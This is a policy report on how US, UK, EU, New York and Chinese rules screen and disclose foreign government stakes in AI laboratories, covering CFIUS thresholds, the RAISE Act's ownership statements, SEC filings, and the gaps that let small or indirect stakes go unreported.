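Many state funds probably want what other investors want. GIC has already made a large profit on Anthropic. If Anthropic caught it passing on secrets, GIC would risk its reputation and its place in future American deals, and Singapore has no leading laboratory that could make full use of the secrets. A holder of 1 percent with no board seat has little to gain from passing on secrets compared with what it could lose.

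G42's experience shows that fear of losing access to American chips can change an investor's behaviour. To keep that access, G42 gave up Huawei equipment and a stake in ByteDance, and it is now considering giving up majority Emirati ownership. The allegation that it merely moved its Chinese holdings elsewhere is a reason for caution, because an investor under pressure can hide a relationship instead of ending it.

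State money can also do good that private investors would not have done. Jacob Helberg, a senior official in the Trump administration, told members of Congress that the Emiratis had almost brought Cerebras back from the dead and that it was now one of America's technological jewels. He was defending his administration's policy, but the company's accounts support his claim about the rescue. Akcigit and colleagues found more patenting by American startups in fields where foreign corporations invested more, although this is again a correlation.

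Their economic model weighs the innovation that foreign corporate investment pays for against the cost of defending against rivals who learn from it. In the baseline version, the best American policy is to cut the barriers to such investment by about half. Higher barriers become worthwhile when the security cost reaches 2.3 percent of GDP, or roughly $700 billion a year today. The exact figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly knowledge would spread without the investment.

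The model suits a market with many startups, where one leak does limited damage. But a handful of laboratories now produce the most capable AI systems, and a leak from one of them could do far more damage. The argument from reputation is also weaker for MGX than for GIC, because MGX's chairman is responsible for his country's security and runs a company that could use the information.

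## Which foreign stakes must be reported for security review?

A foreign government can buy a small, passive stake in an American AI laboratory without reporting it for security review. The duty to report depends mostly on the voting power and other rights that come with the shares, so Singapore and the Gulf states may never have had to report their holdings in OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders can't be certain because the investors have not disclosed their rights and American law keeps security reviews confidential.

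### How CFIUS reviews a deal

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, judges whether a foreign investment threatens national security. The Treasury chairs it. The other permanent members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The Director of National Intelligence and the Labor Department are ex-officio members. Job losses or higher prices are not grounds for the committee to object to a deal.

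The investor and the company usually start the process themselves. They can file a declaration, which is a short form, or a notice, which describes the deal and the investor's owners in much more detail. CFIUS gives the time limits in its annual report for 2025:

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | CFIUS clears the deal, asks for a notice, starts its own review, or tells the parties that it cannot decide from a short form |
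| Review of a notice | 45 days | CFIUS clears the deal or opens an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary cases | CFIUS clears the deal, with or without conditions, or refers it to the president |
| Presidential decision | 15 days | The president lets the deal proceed, suspends it or prohibits it |

A deal under foreign government control goes to an investigation unless CFIUS decides that it will not harm national security.

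The stages for a notice take at most 120 days in total, but many cases last longer. If the parties and the committee have not agreed on conditions by the deadline, the parties often withdraw the notice and refile it, which starts the stages over. In 2025 they withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51. Lapses in government funding also paused the deadlines for more than 120 days in total.

If conditions would keep a security risk under control, CFIUS negotiates a mitigation agreement. For an AI laboratory, the agreement might bar the investor from accessing technical information and require the investor to get permission before buying more shares. It might also require a separate network for sensitive systems and a government-approved security officer. CFIUS used all of these conditions in 2025, though it does not name the companies.

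Only the president can prohibit a deal, and he can also order an investor to sell what it has already bought. He did so for two of the deals that parties notified in 2025. Parties abandoned another ten, some of them for commercial reasons.

Investors file voluntarily because CFIUS can reopen a cleared deal only in special circumstances, such as a false statement or a serious breach of a mitigation agreement. If an investor never files, the committee could order a review years after the purchase.

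### Which stakes the committee may review

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Under its regulations, control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses that power. Important matters include selling the main assets, closing facilities, approving the budget and appointing senior managers. There is no minimum ownership percentage, so an investor with 15 percent could have control if its contract let it veto the budget and choose the chief executive.

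Some common rights of minority shareholders, such as a veto over the sale of the whole company, do not amount to control. An investor with no more than 10 percent of the votes also falls outside the control test if it holds the shares purely as a passive investment.

Since 2020, under a law that Congress passed in 2018, the regulations have also covered stakes too small for control. This extension applies only to companies that make critical technologies, operate certain critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data about Americans. In such a company, CFIUS may review a stake of any size if it gives the foreign investor at least one of these rights:

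- a board seat, an observer seat, or the right to nominate a director
- access to important technical information that is not public
- a part in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

Financial information does not count as technical information, so an investor can read a laboratory's accounts without bringing its stake under review. A stake can still come under review later, even if the investor buys no more shares. For example, if a company gives a passive shareholder an observer seat two years after the purchase, the new right counts as a transaction in itself.

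Qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from the rules on smaller stakes. The exemption does not cover any of the five governments whose funds have invested in the leading American laboratories.

### When filing is compulsory

The parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal in two cases. They can choose a declaration or a full notice.

Filing is compulsory if the American company makes critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor's country, and the investor is getting control or one of the three rights listed above. The same company may therefore have to report an investor from the Gulf but not one from Japan.

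Filing is compulsory in one other case, when an investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a company with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data, and a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the votes in the investor. National, provincial and city governments of the same state count together. If eighteen Chinese government bodies, the number that own part of Moonshot, jointly owned an investor, CFIUS would add up their shares.

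The committee counts a majority holding in an ordinary company as a full holding, whereas analysts calculating a look-through share multiply the percentages. Suppose a foreign city owns 60 percent of fund A, which owns 60 percent of fund B, and both funds are ordinary companies. The city's look-through share of B is 36 percent, below the 49 percent threshold, but the regulations treat the city as owning all of B. B would therefore have to file if it bought 26 percent of the votes in an American company with sensitive data.

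For a partnership, only the state's share of the general partner counts towards the 49 percent. A government could supply 90 percent of a fund's money without triggering this rule if it owned none of the firm that runs the fund.

A party that fails to make a mandatory filing risks a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. CFIUS formally found two failures to file in 2025. The committee can waive the filing requirement for a government-linked investor if the investor shows that its government does not direct its investments and that the investor has cooperated in the past. The committee granted no waivers in 2025.

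### Does a model developer make critical technology?

Critical technologies are mostly goods, software and know-how on American export control lists. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced AI models. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations whose developers keep the weights private, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, but the law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that it was still legally in effect.

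Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule removed the export control on model weights on November 19, 2026. A company is therefore no longer a critical technology business merely because it trains advanced models. Before that date, a developer whose private model exceeded the control's threshold probably was one, and several state funds bought shares in Anthropic and OpenAI while the control was in force. CFIUS generally applies the rules in force when the parties signed the deal, so the repeal does not settle how it would treat those purchases.

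A developer may still make critical technology for other reasons. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, makes rockets that are subject to strict export controls. OpenAI designs AI chips with the chipmaker Broadcom, and the most powerful AI chips are on the control lists. Anthropic's position is less clear. In June 2026 it received an export control order for its models, but the definition of critical technology relies on general lists, so an order to one company may not be enough to meet it.

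Sensitive personal data is the more likely basis for CFIUS jurisdiction over the developer of a popular chatbot. The regulations cover health information, among other types, if a company holds it on more than a million people. Many users ask chatbots about their illnesses, so a chatbot with tens of millions of American users probably meets the test, though the company could dispute whether a chat log is a health record.

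CFIUS can review fewer kinds of stakes in a developer when its power rests only on the developer's data. The regulations define technical information as information needed to make a critical technology, or information about critical infrastructure. If a developer's models are not critical technology, an investor could receive briefings on how the company trains them, and CFIUS could not review the stake unless the investor also had a board seat, an observer seat or a say in decisions. The repeal of the weights control therefore weakened the review of access to technical information, the kind of access that matters most at an AI laboratory.

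### Four invented deals

Suppose an American developer holds sensitive data on millions of people but makes no critical technology. A fund wholly owned by a foreign government, not one of the four exempt governments, wants to invest.

| Deal | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| The fund buys 3 percent, with ordinary votes and no other rights | No | No |
| The fund buys 3 percent and gets an observer seat | Yes | No |
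| The fund buys 26 percent of the votes and gets a board seat | Yes | Yes |
| The government supplies 40 percent of the money in an American-run fund, which buys 10 percent | No, if the government is a passive partner | No |

In the first deal, the fund owns far too little of the company to control it and has none of the three rights. Voting its shares does not count as taking part in decisions. GIC's 1 percent stake in Anthropic and the holdings of MGX, Qatar and Temasek would also fall into this category if they come with no special rights.

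The observer seat makes the second deal subject to review even though the fund has bought no more shares. Filing is voluntary because the fund's 3 percent stake is far below the 25 percent threshold. Filing would be compulsory if the developer also made technology, such as an advanced chip, that it needed a licence to export to the fund's country.

The third deal meets both government thresholds, since the state owns all of the fund and the fund gets more than a quarter of the votes. If the fund got 24 percent of the votes, CFIUS could still review the deal, but the parties would not have to file. The voting threshold does not depend on the economic value of the stake. If Anthropic were the target, a fund with 26 percent of its Class A shares would cast only about 13 percent of the votes on most matters, because of the founders' special share, and a fund with Class N shares would cast none.

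In the fourth deal the government indirectly owns 4 percent of the developer, more than in the first two, but others choose the investments and cast the votes. The regulations exempt a foreign limited partner, even one with a seat on the fund's advisory committee, if an American general partner manages the fund alone and the committee cannot approve or block investments. The foreign partner must also be unable to dismiss the general partner on its own, have no access to the developer's technical information, and hold none of the other rights that bring a small stake under review.

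These conditions are sensible if everyone keeps to the contract. But a partner that supplies 40 percent of a fund's money may have influence that no contract mentions, because the manager will want that partner to invest in the next fund. CFIUS could act if it learned of an informal arrangement, but the parties would have no duty to report the deal.

### What the committee did in 2025

| CFIUS activity | 2024 | 2025 |
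|---|---|---|
| Notices | 209 | 207 |
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Mitigation agreements and conditions monitored at year-end | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits to check compliance | 79 | 40 |
| Filing requests for deals nobody had reported | 12 | 9 |
| Presidential decisions | 2 | 2 |

The 2024 figures come from National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report* and Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025*, both by practising lawyers. Most declarations are still voluntary. Of the 140 filed in 2025, 51 were compulsory, compared with 36 of 109 in 2023. CFIUS cleared 92 of the 2025 declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases.

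CFIUS imposed conditions or agreed them with the parties for 25 notices, or 12 percent. A mitigation agreement allowed the deal to go ahead in only 15 of these cases. In seven others the parties were abandoning the deal, and in the rest the conditions protected sensitive assets while the review continued. The share of deals that CFIUS cleared with an agreement has fallen from 23 percent in 2022 to 7 percent, and the Trump administration wants to rely on such agreements less.

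Fewer agreements can mean either fewer burdens on harmless investors or looser supervision. The drop in site visits is more worrying, because CFIUS was still monitoring 234 sets of conditions. Unless some visits covered several agreements, more than four in five of those sets had no site visit in 2025. The committee also relies on company reports and outside auditors, but a breach such as an informal technical briefing would be hard to find in a written report.

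CFIUS also looks for unreported deals, using tips, media reports, intelligence and commercial databases. In 2025 it spotted thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. An unreported investment is therefore unlikely to lead to a filing request. This doesn't show that the committee let dangerous deals through, since most foreign investments are harmless and many of the possible cases were probably outside its powers.

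The statistics don't show whether CFIUS has examined any government stake in a leading AI laboratory. Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 notices, behind only China with 33 and Japan with 23, according to Mondaq's *Annual Report Shows CFIUS Remains Busy In 2025*. Singaporean investors filed 13 declarations, up from five in 2024. These totals combine state funds with private investors, and software companies with chemical companies. The committee must keep even the existence of a filing secret, so the public usually learns of a review only when a company announces it, as Cerebras did after CFIUS cleared G42's investment.

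### The Known Investor Program

In February 2025 President Trump ordered faster security reviews for investors from allied countries, on condition that they limit their ties to America's adversaries. The Treasury announced the Known Investor Program three months later. An investor in the program answers a long questionnaire before it has a deal to report, so that officials don't have to study its ownership from scratch each time. Answering it does not guarantee approval or change the legal time limits.

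The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), which invited comments until March, set out draft criteria for the program. An applicant would need to have submitted at least three deals to CFIUS in the past three years and expect to submit another within a year. The criteria are not formally limited to particular countries, as Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) pointed out, so a Gulf fund could qualify.

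Much of the draft concerns ties to "adversary countries", a list that includes China, Russia and Iran. An applicant is not eligible if:

- an adversary government holds more than 10 percent of it or can appoint a director
- another person or company from an adversary country holds more than 25 percent
- any director or senior officer lives in an adversary country or is a citizen of one
- it knowingly uses equipment from companies on certain American blacklists

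The ban on equipment could be the hardest condition for state investors to meet. A fund that uses Huawei networking equipment in its offices would be ineligible, even if its investment decisions were fully independent. A sovereign wealth fund with dozens of subsidiaries would have to check each one it wanted to include.

Eligible applicants must then identify everyone who holds more than 5 percent of them and describe their limited partners and usual co-investors. They must also disclose any subsidies from adversary governments and list their investments in those countries, along with plans for the next two years. Owning Chinese companies does not in itself disqualify an applicant, which matters for Singapore's state investors because they have large Chinese portfolios.

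The questionnaire also covers the applicant's behaviour as a shareholder. The Treasury asks which vetoes the investor normally negotiates, how often it has used them in the past five years, and how its board representatives share information inside the organisation. For a state fund with stakes in several AI companies, officials would learn more about its influence from these answers than from the percentage it owns of each company.

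The program has not opened to the public. The Treasury has tested it on a group of frequent filers, and an article on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, described it as still invitation-only after the annual report came out in August 2026. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in September that the full launch should come in 2027.

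### Can hidden owners defeat it?

The most detailed objection comes from Swift and Soh of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. They support a faster process for allies but argue that the real danger comes from investors who hide their ownership and so will not volunteer for a questionnaire. An adversary can set up an American company in minutes without naming its owners. Americans form more than two million companies a year, far too many for CFIUS to check.

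This objection is right about detection but overstates the legal gap. An American company under foreign control still counts as a foreign investor under the CFIUS regulations, so a Delaware address doesn't exempt it, though its owners may go undetected. Canyon Bridge, the Californian firm that tried to buy Lattice Semiconductor with Chinese state money, at first planned to rely on its American address to avoid a review, according to Swift and Soh. Lattice and the lawyers persuaded it to file, and the president blocked the deal. The outcome might have been different if Lattice had been less cautious.

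Ownership can also be hidden behind companies in friendly countries. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a German drug company, owned by a Chinese investment firm, that wanted to buy a second German company with operations in the United States. CFIUS noticed the Chinese ownership, which is some evidence that it can trace a chain of owners, but cases it missed would not appear in such an account.

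The draft criteria cover indirect holdings but give no formula for calculating them, so a government stake held through another company could fall below the 10 percent limit. Suppose the Chinese government owns 60 percent of a company that owns 16 percent of an applicant. Multiplying the two gives 9.6 percent, just under the limit. If the Treasury instead treated a majority holding as a full holding, as the rules on compulsory filing do, the result would be 16 percent and the applicant would be ineligible. If officials admitted the applicant, they would still learn about the Chinese company from the questionnaire, because its 16 percent stake is above the 5 percent disclosure threshold.

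Swift and Soh propose going much further by having CFIUS review some new businesses that foreigners start in America. CFIUS generally can't review these now unless they are near sensitive sites, so a foreign state could found an AI laboratory in California and hire researchers from rival laboratories without a review. This might be an easier way to gain know-how than negotiating for an observer seat.

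Swift and Soh would also bar investors from countries that help adversaries evade sanctions, and they cite intermediaries in Singapore that have arranged sales of sanctioned oil to China. If the Treasury applied that idea to whole countries, it could exclude GIC and Temasek because of what private oil traders did. It would be fairer to judge the funds by their own ownership and conduct. Swift and Soh's remaining proposal, fuller disclosure of who owns American companies, would help CFIUS with every kind of deal, and they are right that a questionnaire investors fill out voluntarily cannot replace it.

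### Britain and the European Union

Britain relies more on a simple ownership threshold. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government before its shares or votes in a company rise above 25 percent if the company works in a listed sensitive sector, such as AI. This applies to all buyers, British or foreign, private or state-owned. A deal completed without the required approval is legally void, a harsher consequence than the American fine.

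Of the four invented deals, only the 26 percent purchase would need notification in Britain. The government can call in a smaller stake for review if it gives the buyer material influence over a company's policy, but it normally loses that power five years after the deal. As drafted in 2021, the AI category covers only AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics and for cyber security. A developer of general-purpose models that do security work probably falls within it, while one that makes only a writing assistant might not.

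The British government's use of its powers is harder to predict. RUSI's September 2026 commentary *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* describes a long-running tension between protecting strategic industries and attracting foreign investment. It is also unclear which capabilities the current government will decide Britain must control.

In the European Union, national governments make the screening decisions. A 2019 regulation lets member states and the European Commission share information and comment on each other's cases, but it doesn't require states to screen investments. Under it, officials may consider whether a foreign government controls or funds the investor. The regulation excludes purely financial holdings that give the investor no part in running the company, so a passive 3 percent stake would fall outside it, as it does under American rules.

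Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in December 2025 on a replacement for the EU's 2019 screening rules. Every member state will have to screen foreign investment in a common list of sensitive areas that includes AI. The new rules will also cover purchases by a European company that a non-European investor controls, which would make it harder for a foreign state to avoid screening by investing through a subsidiary in another member state. Governments have 18 months to prepare after the regulation enters into force, so it can't apply before mid-2027, and the 2019 rules still govern deals in late 2026. National governments will still make the final decisions, so two of them could treat the same investor differently.

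## Who can find out who owns an AI company?

CFIUS keeps its filings secret, and a passive investor may never have to make one. Journalists, customers and other governments therefore rely on records that mostly exist for other purposes, such as protecting stock-market investors or catching money launderers. Each type of record has its own threshold and definition of an owner. A New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 specifically requires developers of frontier models to disclose their ownership.

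An AI company keeps a list of its shareholders and knows more about its ownership than any outsider, but it may not know who invested in a fund on that list. Delaware, the legal home of many American companies, does not publish shareholder lists. A private company that sells shares in the United States usually files a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The form lists the amount raised and the number of investors, but not their names.

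### New York's ownership statement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is mainly a safety law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also requires them to disclose who owns them. California's otherwise similar law, SB 53, does not require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

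New York's ownership rules are in section 1428, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026). A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and a developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The rules apply wherever the developer is based, so a Chinese developer of that size would have to file if it offered a frontier model to New Yorkers. A startup with little revenue would not have to file, even if it had raised billions from a sovereign wealth fund.

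The statement gives the developer's names, addresses and three contact people, as well as its owners. Which owners it must list depends on whether the developer or its ultimate parent trades on a stock market:

| Developer or ultimate parent | Current owners to list | Former owners to list |
|---|---|---|
| Privately or closely held | Everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more | Everyone who did so in the past five years |
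| Publicly traded | Everyone who beneficially owns 50 percent or more | None |

A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. A private developer that files in January and gains a new 7 percent shareholder in March would have to file again, though the section sets no deadline in days.

The fines are small. After notice and a hearing, the state can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false information stays uncorrected, which adds up to $365,000 over a year. It can also collect any unpaid share of the scheme's running costs, which the large developers split. If a developer fails to file a required document, the attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026),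 a summary by the law firm Wiley, counts the disclosure statement among those documents.

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, runs it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

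### Gaps in the New York text

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed ownership statements, without their contact details. It is unclear whether the list will name the owners. The exception for contact details suggests that the legislature expected more of each statement to become public, since a list of company names would hardly need one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from the state's public-records law, but the exemption does not mention ownership statements. A journalist could therefore request one, though the developer might object that it contains trade secrets.

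The act does not define "beneficially own". Suppose a sovereign wealth fund supplied 80 percent of the money in a partnership that owns 10 percent of a developer. If beneficial ownership means a share of the value, the fund owns 8 percent and belongs on the list. If it means the power to vote or sell the shares, the general partner belongs there instead, and the list would not show the state's stake. DIGIT can define the term by regulation.

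The definition of "person" causes a smaller problem. It covers individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization", so a foreign ministry is probably not a person. The list of current owners still includes ministries because it covers "persons or entities". The list of former owners covers only "persons", so it might omit a ministry that sold a 6 percent stake last year. Most state funds are companies, so they would have a harder time arguing that they are not persons.

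### What the 50 percent threshold means for listed developers

Of the three American laboratories with known state investors, only OpenAI is likely to be private when the law takes effect. Anthropic went public six weeks earlier, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June. Google and Meta are also public. OpenAI will have to disclose large holders such as Microsoft, but the UAE's known purchases total less than 3 percent of the company. The first statements will therefore probably show no government stake in any of these laboratories.

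Hardly anyone owns half of a large listed company. If "interest" in the act means a share of the company's value, Anthropic may have nobody to list, since its largest reported shareholder, Amazon, has 14.7 percent. If it also covers votes, Anthropic would list its founders' holding company, which has 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. xAI would list SpaceX, and perhaps Elon Musk if he has enough of SpaceX's votes. Neither company would list a state fund with 10 percent.

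The legislature may have exempted listed companies because federal law already requires them to disclose their current 5 percent holders. But the prospectus ownership table has no real equivalent to the five-year look-back, which Anthropic avoids by having listed in time. Had it stayed private, it would probably have had to list the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose administrators sold a stake of nearly 8 percent in 2024. One of the buyers was a company owned by Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund.

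### American securities filings

A company that sells shares to the American public must include a table in its prospectus listing everyone who beneficially owns more than 5 percent of any class of voting shares, along with its directors and senior executives, however much they own. After the listing, an investor who crosses 5 percent of a listed voting class must report it to the SEC, normally within five business days. Investors who want to influence the company file Schedule 13D, and passive investors file the shorter Schedule 13G. Some large institutions can wait until 45 days after the end of the quarter. Anyone can read these filings for free.

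The 5 percent threshold applies to each voting class, so when a company has several classes, a holder can reach it with less than 5 percent of the whole company. Anthropic has roughly 7.4 billion Class A shares, and 5 percent of them is 370 million, worth about $31 billion at the listing price, compared with $54 billion for 5 percent of the whole company. GIC, which has 181 million shares, would have to more than double its stake before it had to file. A holder of only non-voting shares generally doesn't have to file, although Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the stakes of Amazon and Alphabet, which are largely non-voting.

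In securities law, a beneficial owner is anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell the shares. A government that is only a limited partner in a fund therefore does not normally appear in ownership filings, while a government agency that runs a fund as general partner must report all of the fund's shares. Investors who agree to act together count as one, so eighteen government bodies with 0.5 percent each would have to report a joint 9 percent if they agreed to coordinate their votes, but none would have to report without an agreement.

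Smaller stakes can appear in Form 13F, which investment managers with discretion over more than $100 million in American listed shares must file every quarter. The form has no minimum percentage for each company. Saudi Arabia's PIF and Singapore's Temasek both file it. A state fund's 1 percent stake in Anthropic could therefore first become public in mid-February 2027, when reports for the end of 2026 are due. The form combines all the holdings a manager controls, so it does not show whose money is invested.

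None of these rules apply to private developers, and even for listed developers they do not cover contractual rights well. For example, a shareholder with a 2 percent stake and an observer seat could be missing from the prospectus table.

### The federal ownership register

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. The act required each company to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) which individuals owned at least 25 percent of it or had substantial control over it. The register was never public, but law enforcement and national security agencies could use it, as could banks with a customer's consent.

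Large operating companies were always exempt from the register, so an AI laboratory with hundreds of employees did not have to file. The register mattered more for the special purpose vehicles that buy shares in laboratories, but many of those run by professional fund advisers were also exempt. It also recorded individuals rather than governments, so a state's holding would have appeared, if at all, under the name of an official who controlled it.

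Reporting began in January 2024 and stopped for American companies in March 2025, when the Treasury said it would no longer enforce the rule against them and then exempted them. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a rule it announced on August 11, 2026. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in an American state still report, and they report only their foreign owners. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) adds that FinCEN will remove, as far as practicable, the information American companies have already filed.

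The law firm Foley Hoag points out in *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) that the rule could let foreign owners avoid reporting by forming an American company. A foreign fund that buys shares through a new Delaware company now reports nothing. A Cayman Islands company would usually report nothing either, because owning shares alone does not normally require it to register in an American state.

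On October 27, 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption. They say it removes more than 99.9 percent of the entities that would otherwise report, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. They also want the court to stop the deletion, which FinCEN plans to finish by February 2027. The exemption remains in effect, and it is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. The duty to report could return if the states win. A later administration could also restore it, since a federal appeals court held in December 2025 that the law is constitutional on its face.

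Deleted records would be harder to replace. The purge covers everything that American companies filed, apparently including the names of their foreign owners, even though the Treasury looks for hidden foreign investors as chair of CFIUS. Banks must still identify a company's owners when it first opens an account, but since February 2026 they have not had to repeat the check for each new account. Investigators also have to find the right bank before they can ask for its records.

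### China's two layers

China's company register is far more open than anything in the United States. Anyone can look up a limited liability company's shareholders or a partnership's partners, however small their stakes. Commercial databases repackage the data, though some cut off foreign users in 2023.

Many AI startups have a parent company abroad, which the register leaves out. The parent is usually registered in the Cayman Islands, where its shareholder list is not public. Beneath it is a Hong Kong company, and beneath that is the Chinese operating company. Hong Kong publishes shareholder lists, but the Hong Kong company's list normally names only the parent. Government funds usually appear as shareholders of the Chinese company, because they invest yuan in it.

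The two layers can also be connected by contract instead of shares. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of some internet businesses, so the Cayman parent may sign agreements that give it the operating company's profits and control over its decisions, while a founder remains the registered owner. The public register can then list a founder as owning 99 percent of the operating company, even though the founder has promised most of the benefits to the Cayman parent.

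The parent company's owners become public when it lists on a stock exchange. A Hong Kong prospectus names the main shareholders and usually the earlier investors, and after listing, holders of 5 percent or more must report changes in their stakes. A mainland prospectus also identifies which shareholders are state-owned. DeepSeek's planned Shanghai listing would therefore reveal more about its owners than its current register entry does.

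Chinese developers are giving up the offshore layer under pressure from regulators. StepFun has done so, and WireScreen reports that Moonshot is considering doing the same before a Hong Kong listing.

This should make Chinese registers more complete, but only until a company converts to joint-stock form, which a mainland company must do before listing its shares. After that, the register includes only the founding shareholders, and investors who buy in later need not appear. StepFun converted in April 2026, so its next entry may show its owners at that time but omit anyone who has invested since.

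### How analysts follow a chain

An analyst starts with the operating company's registration number and legal name, which is often unrelated to its brand. The company register lists the shareholders. The analyst traces the owners of each shareholder, layer by layer, until reaching a person, a government body or a company whose owners are not public. The completed chains give the look-through share, which includes stakes held through other companies, such as the 18.1 percent of Moonshot that WireScreen traced to government bodies.

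Most of the errors come from information missing from the entries. A partnership's entry shows how much capital each partner promised, but not who votes or how the partners divide the profits. One person may also hold shares on behalf of another under an unpublished agreement. When an ownership chain passes through a listed company, the company's reports usually name only the largest shareholders, so the owners of the remaining shares are not identified.

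Outdated records are another source of error. Suppose a city has put 50 million yuan into a 100 million yuan fund that owns 10 percent of a startup, which gives the city an indirect stake of 5 percent. If the fund then raises another 100 million yuan from private partners without buying more of the startup, the city's stake falls to 2.5 percent. The startup's register doesn't change, and an analyst who used last year's record for the fund would report twice the true figure.

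Other documents can fill some of these gaps. A publicly listed investor may have to describe a purchase to its shareholders, as Kairun did with DeepSeek, and WireScreen uses such disclosures to find stakes held abroad. WireScreen also grades each of its figures as filed, measured, reported or assessed. The grades help readers distinguish a percentage printed in a prospectus from one that an analyst calculated through four layers of ownership, since both look equally precise.

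### A 4 percent stake, source by source

Take an invented state that wholly owns two funds. Fund A holds 1 percent of an American developer in its own name. Fund B supplied half the money for a special purpose vehicle, a Delaware company that holds 6 percent of the developer. A private American manager runs the vehicle and casts its votes. The state's look-through share is:

1% + (0.50 × 6%) = 4%

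In this example, the developer is large enough to be covered by the RAISE Act, it has one class of shares, and neither fund has special rights.

| Source | If the developer is private | If the developer is listed in the US |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act statement | The vehicle, with 6 percent | Nobody |
| SEC ownership filings | Nothing | The vehicle and its manager, with 6 percent |
| Quarterly 13F reports | Nothing | Fund A's 1 percent, if fund A has to file |
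| Federal ownership register | Nothing | Nothing |
| CFIUS | No duty to file, and any filing is secret | No duty to file, and any filing is secret |

The 4 percent does not appear in any source. Public sources show at most fund A's 1 percent and the name of the vehicle, but not who invested in it. If fund B had supplied 70 percent of the vehicle's money, the state's share would be 5.2 percent. In New York, a private developer would then have to list the state if DIGIT defined ownership by value, but not if it defined ownership by votes.

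Suppose that the developer, the vehicle and both funds are Chinese companies, and that the developer has not yet converted to joint-stock form. The developer's register entry would list fund A with 1 percent and the vehicle with 6 percent. The vehicle's entry would list fund B with half, and the funds' entries would list the government. Anyone could work out the government's 4 percent stake from these entries in an afternoon. If the government had invested through a Cayman parent instead, the Chinese register would not show its stake.

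### What wider disclosure would cost

According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*, FinCEN justified its exemption by citing privacy and the burden of reporting. The burden was real when tens of millions of businesses had to report, many of them one-person firms. But burden is a poor objection to section 1428, which covers a handful of companies with revenue above $500 million and professional staff to manage their shareholder records.

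A foreign government buying into an AI laboratory also has a weaker claim to privacy than a family that owns a shop, which may have good reason to keep its address out of a government database. Disclosure can still harm state funds commercially. Rivals can use a published stake and the company's valuation to estimate what the fund paid, and sellers may raise their prices if they know that a large fund is still buying. Publishing the figures a year late would prevent most of that harm.

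Companies would also face some difficulty, because fund managers often promise their limited partners confidentiality. A developer that asked every fund to name its state investors might get refusals, or lose a fund to a competitor that did not ask. The loss would probably be small if the rule required only names, because GIC, MGX and Qatar's fund already let developers announce their participation. These investors have been much less willing to publish how much they invest and what rights they receive.

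Supporters argue mainly that broader registers would help law enforcement. Oregon's attorney general, who leads the suit against FinCEN, says ownership records help police and prosecutors catch money launderers, fraudsters and tax cheats (Nguyen, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration's Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*). For AI companies, the main benefit would be that a defence ministry choosing a chatbot could check who had a stake in the supplier, and CFIUS, which already uses media reports to find unreported deals, would get more leads. Publication also protects the records, because an administration that deleted the official database couldn't recall copies others had made.

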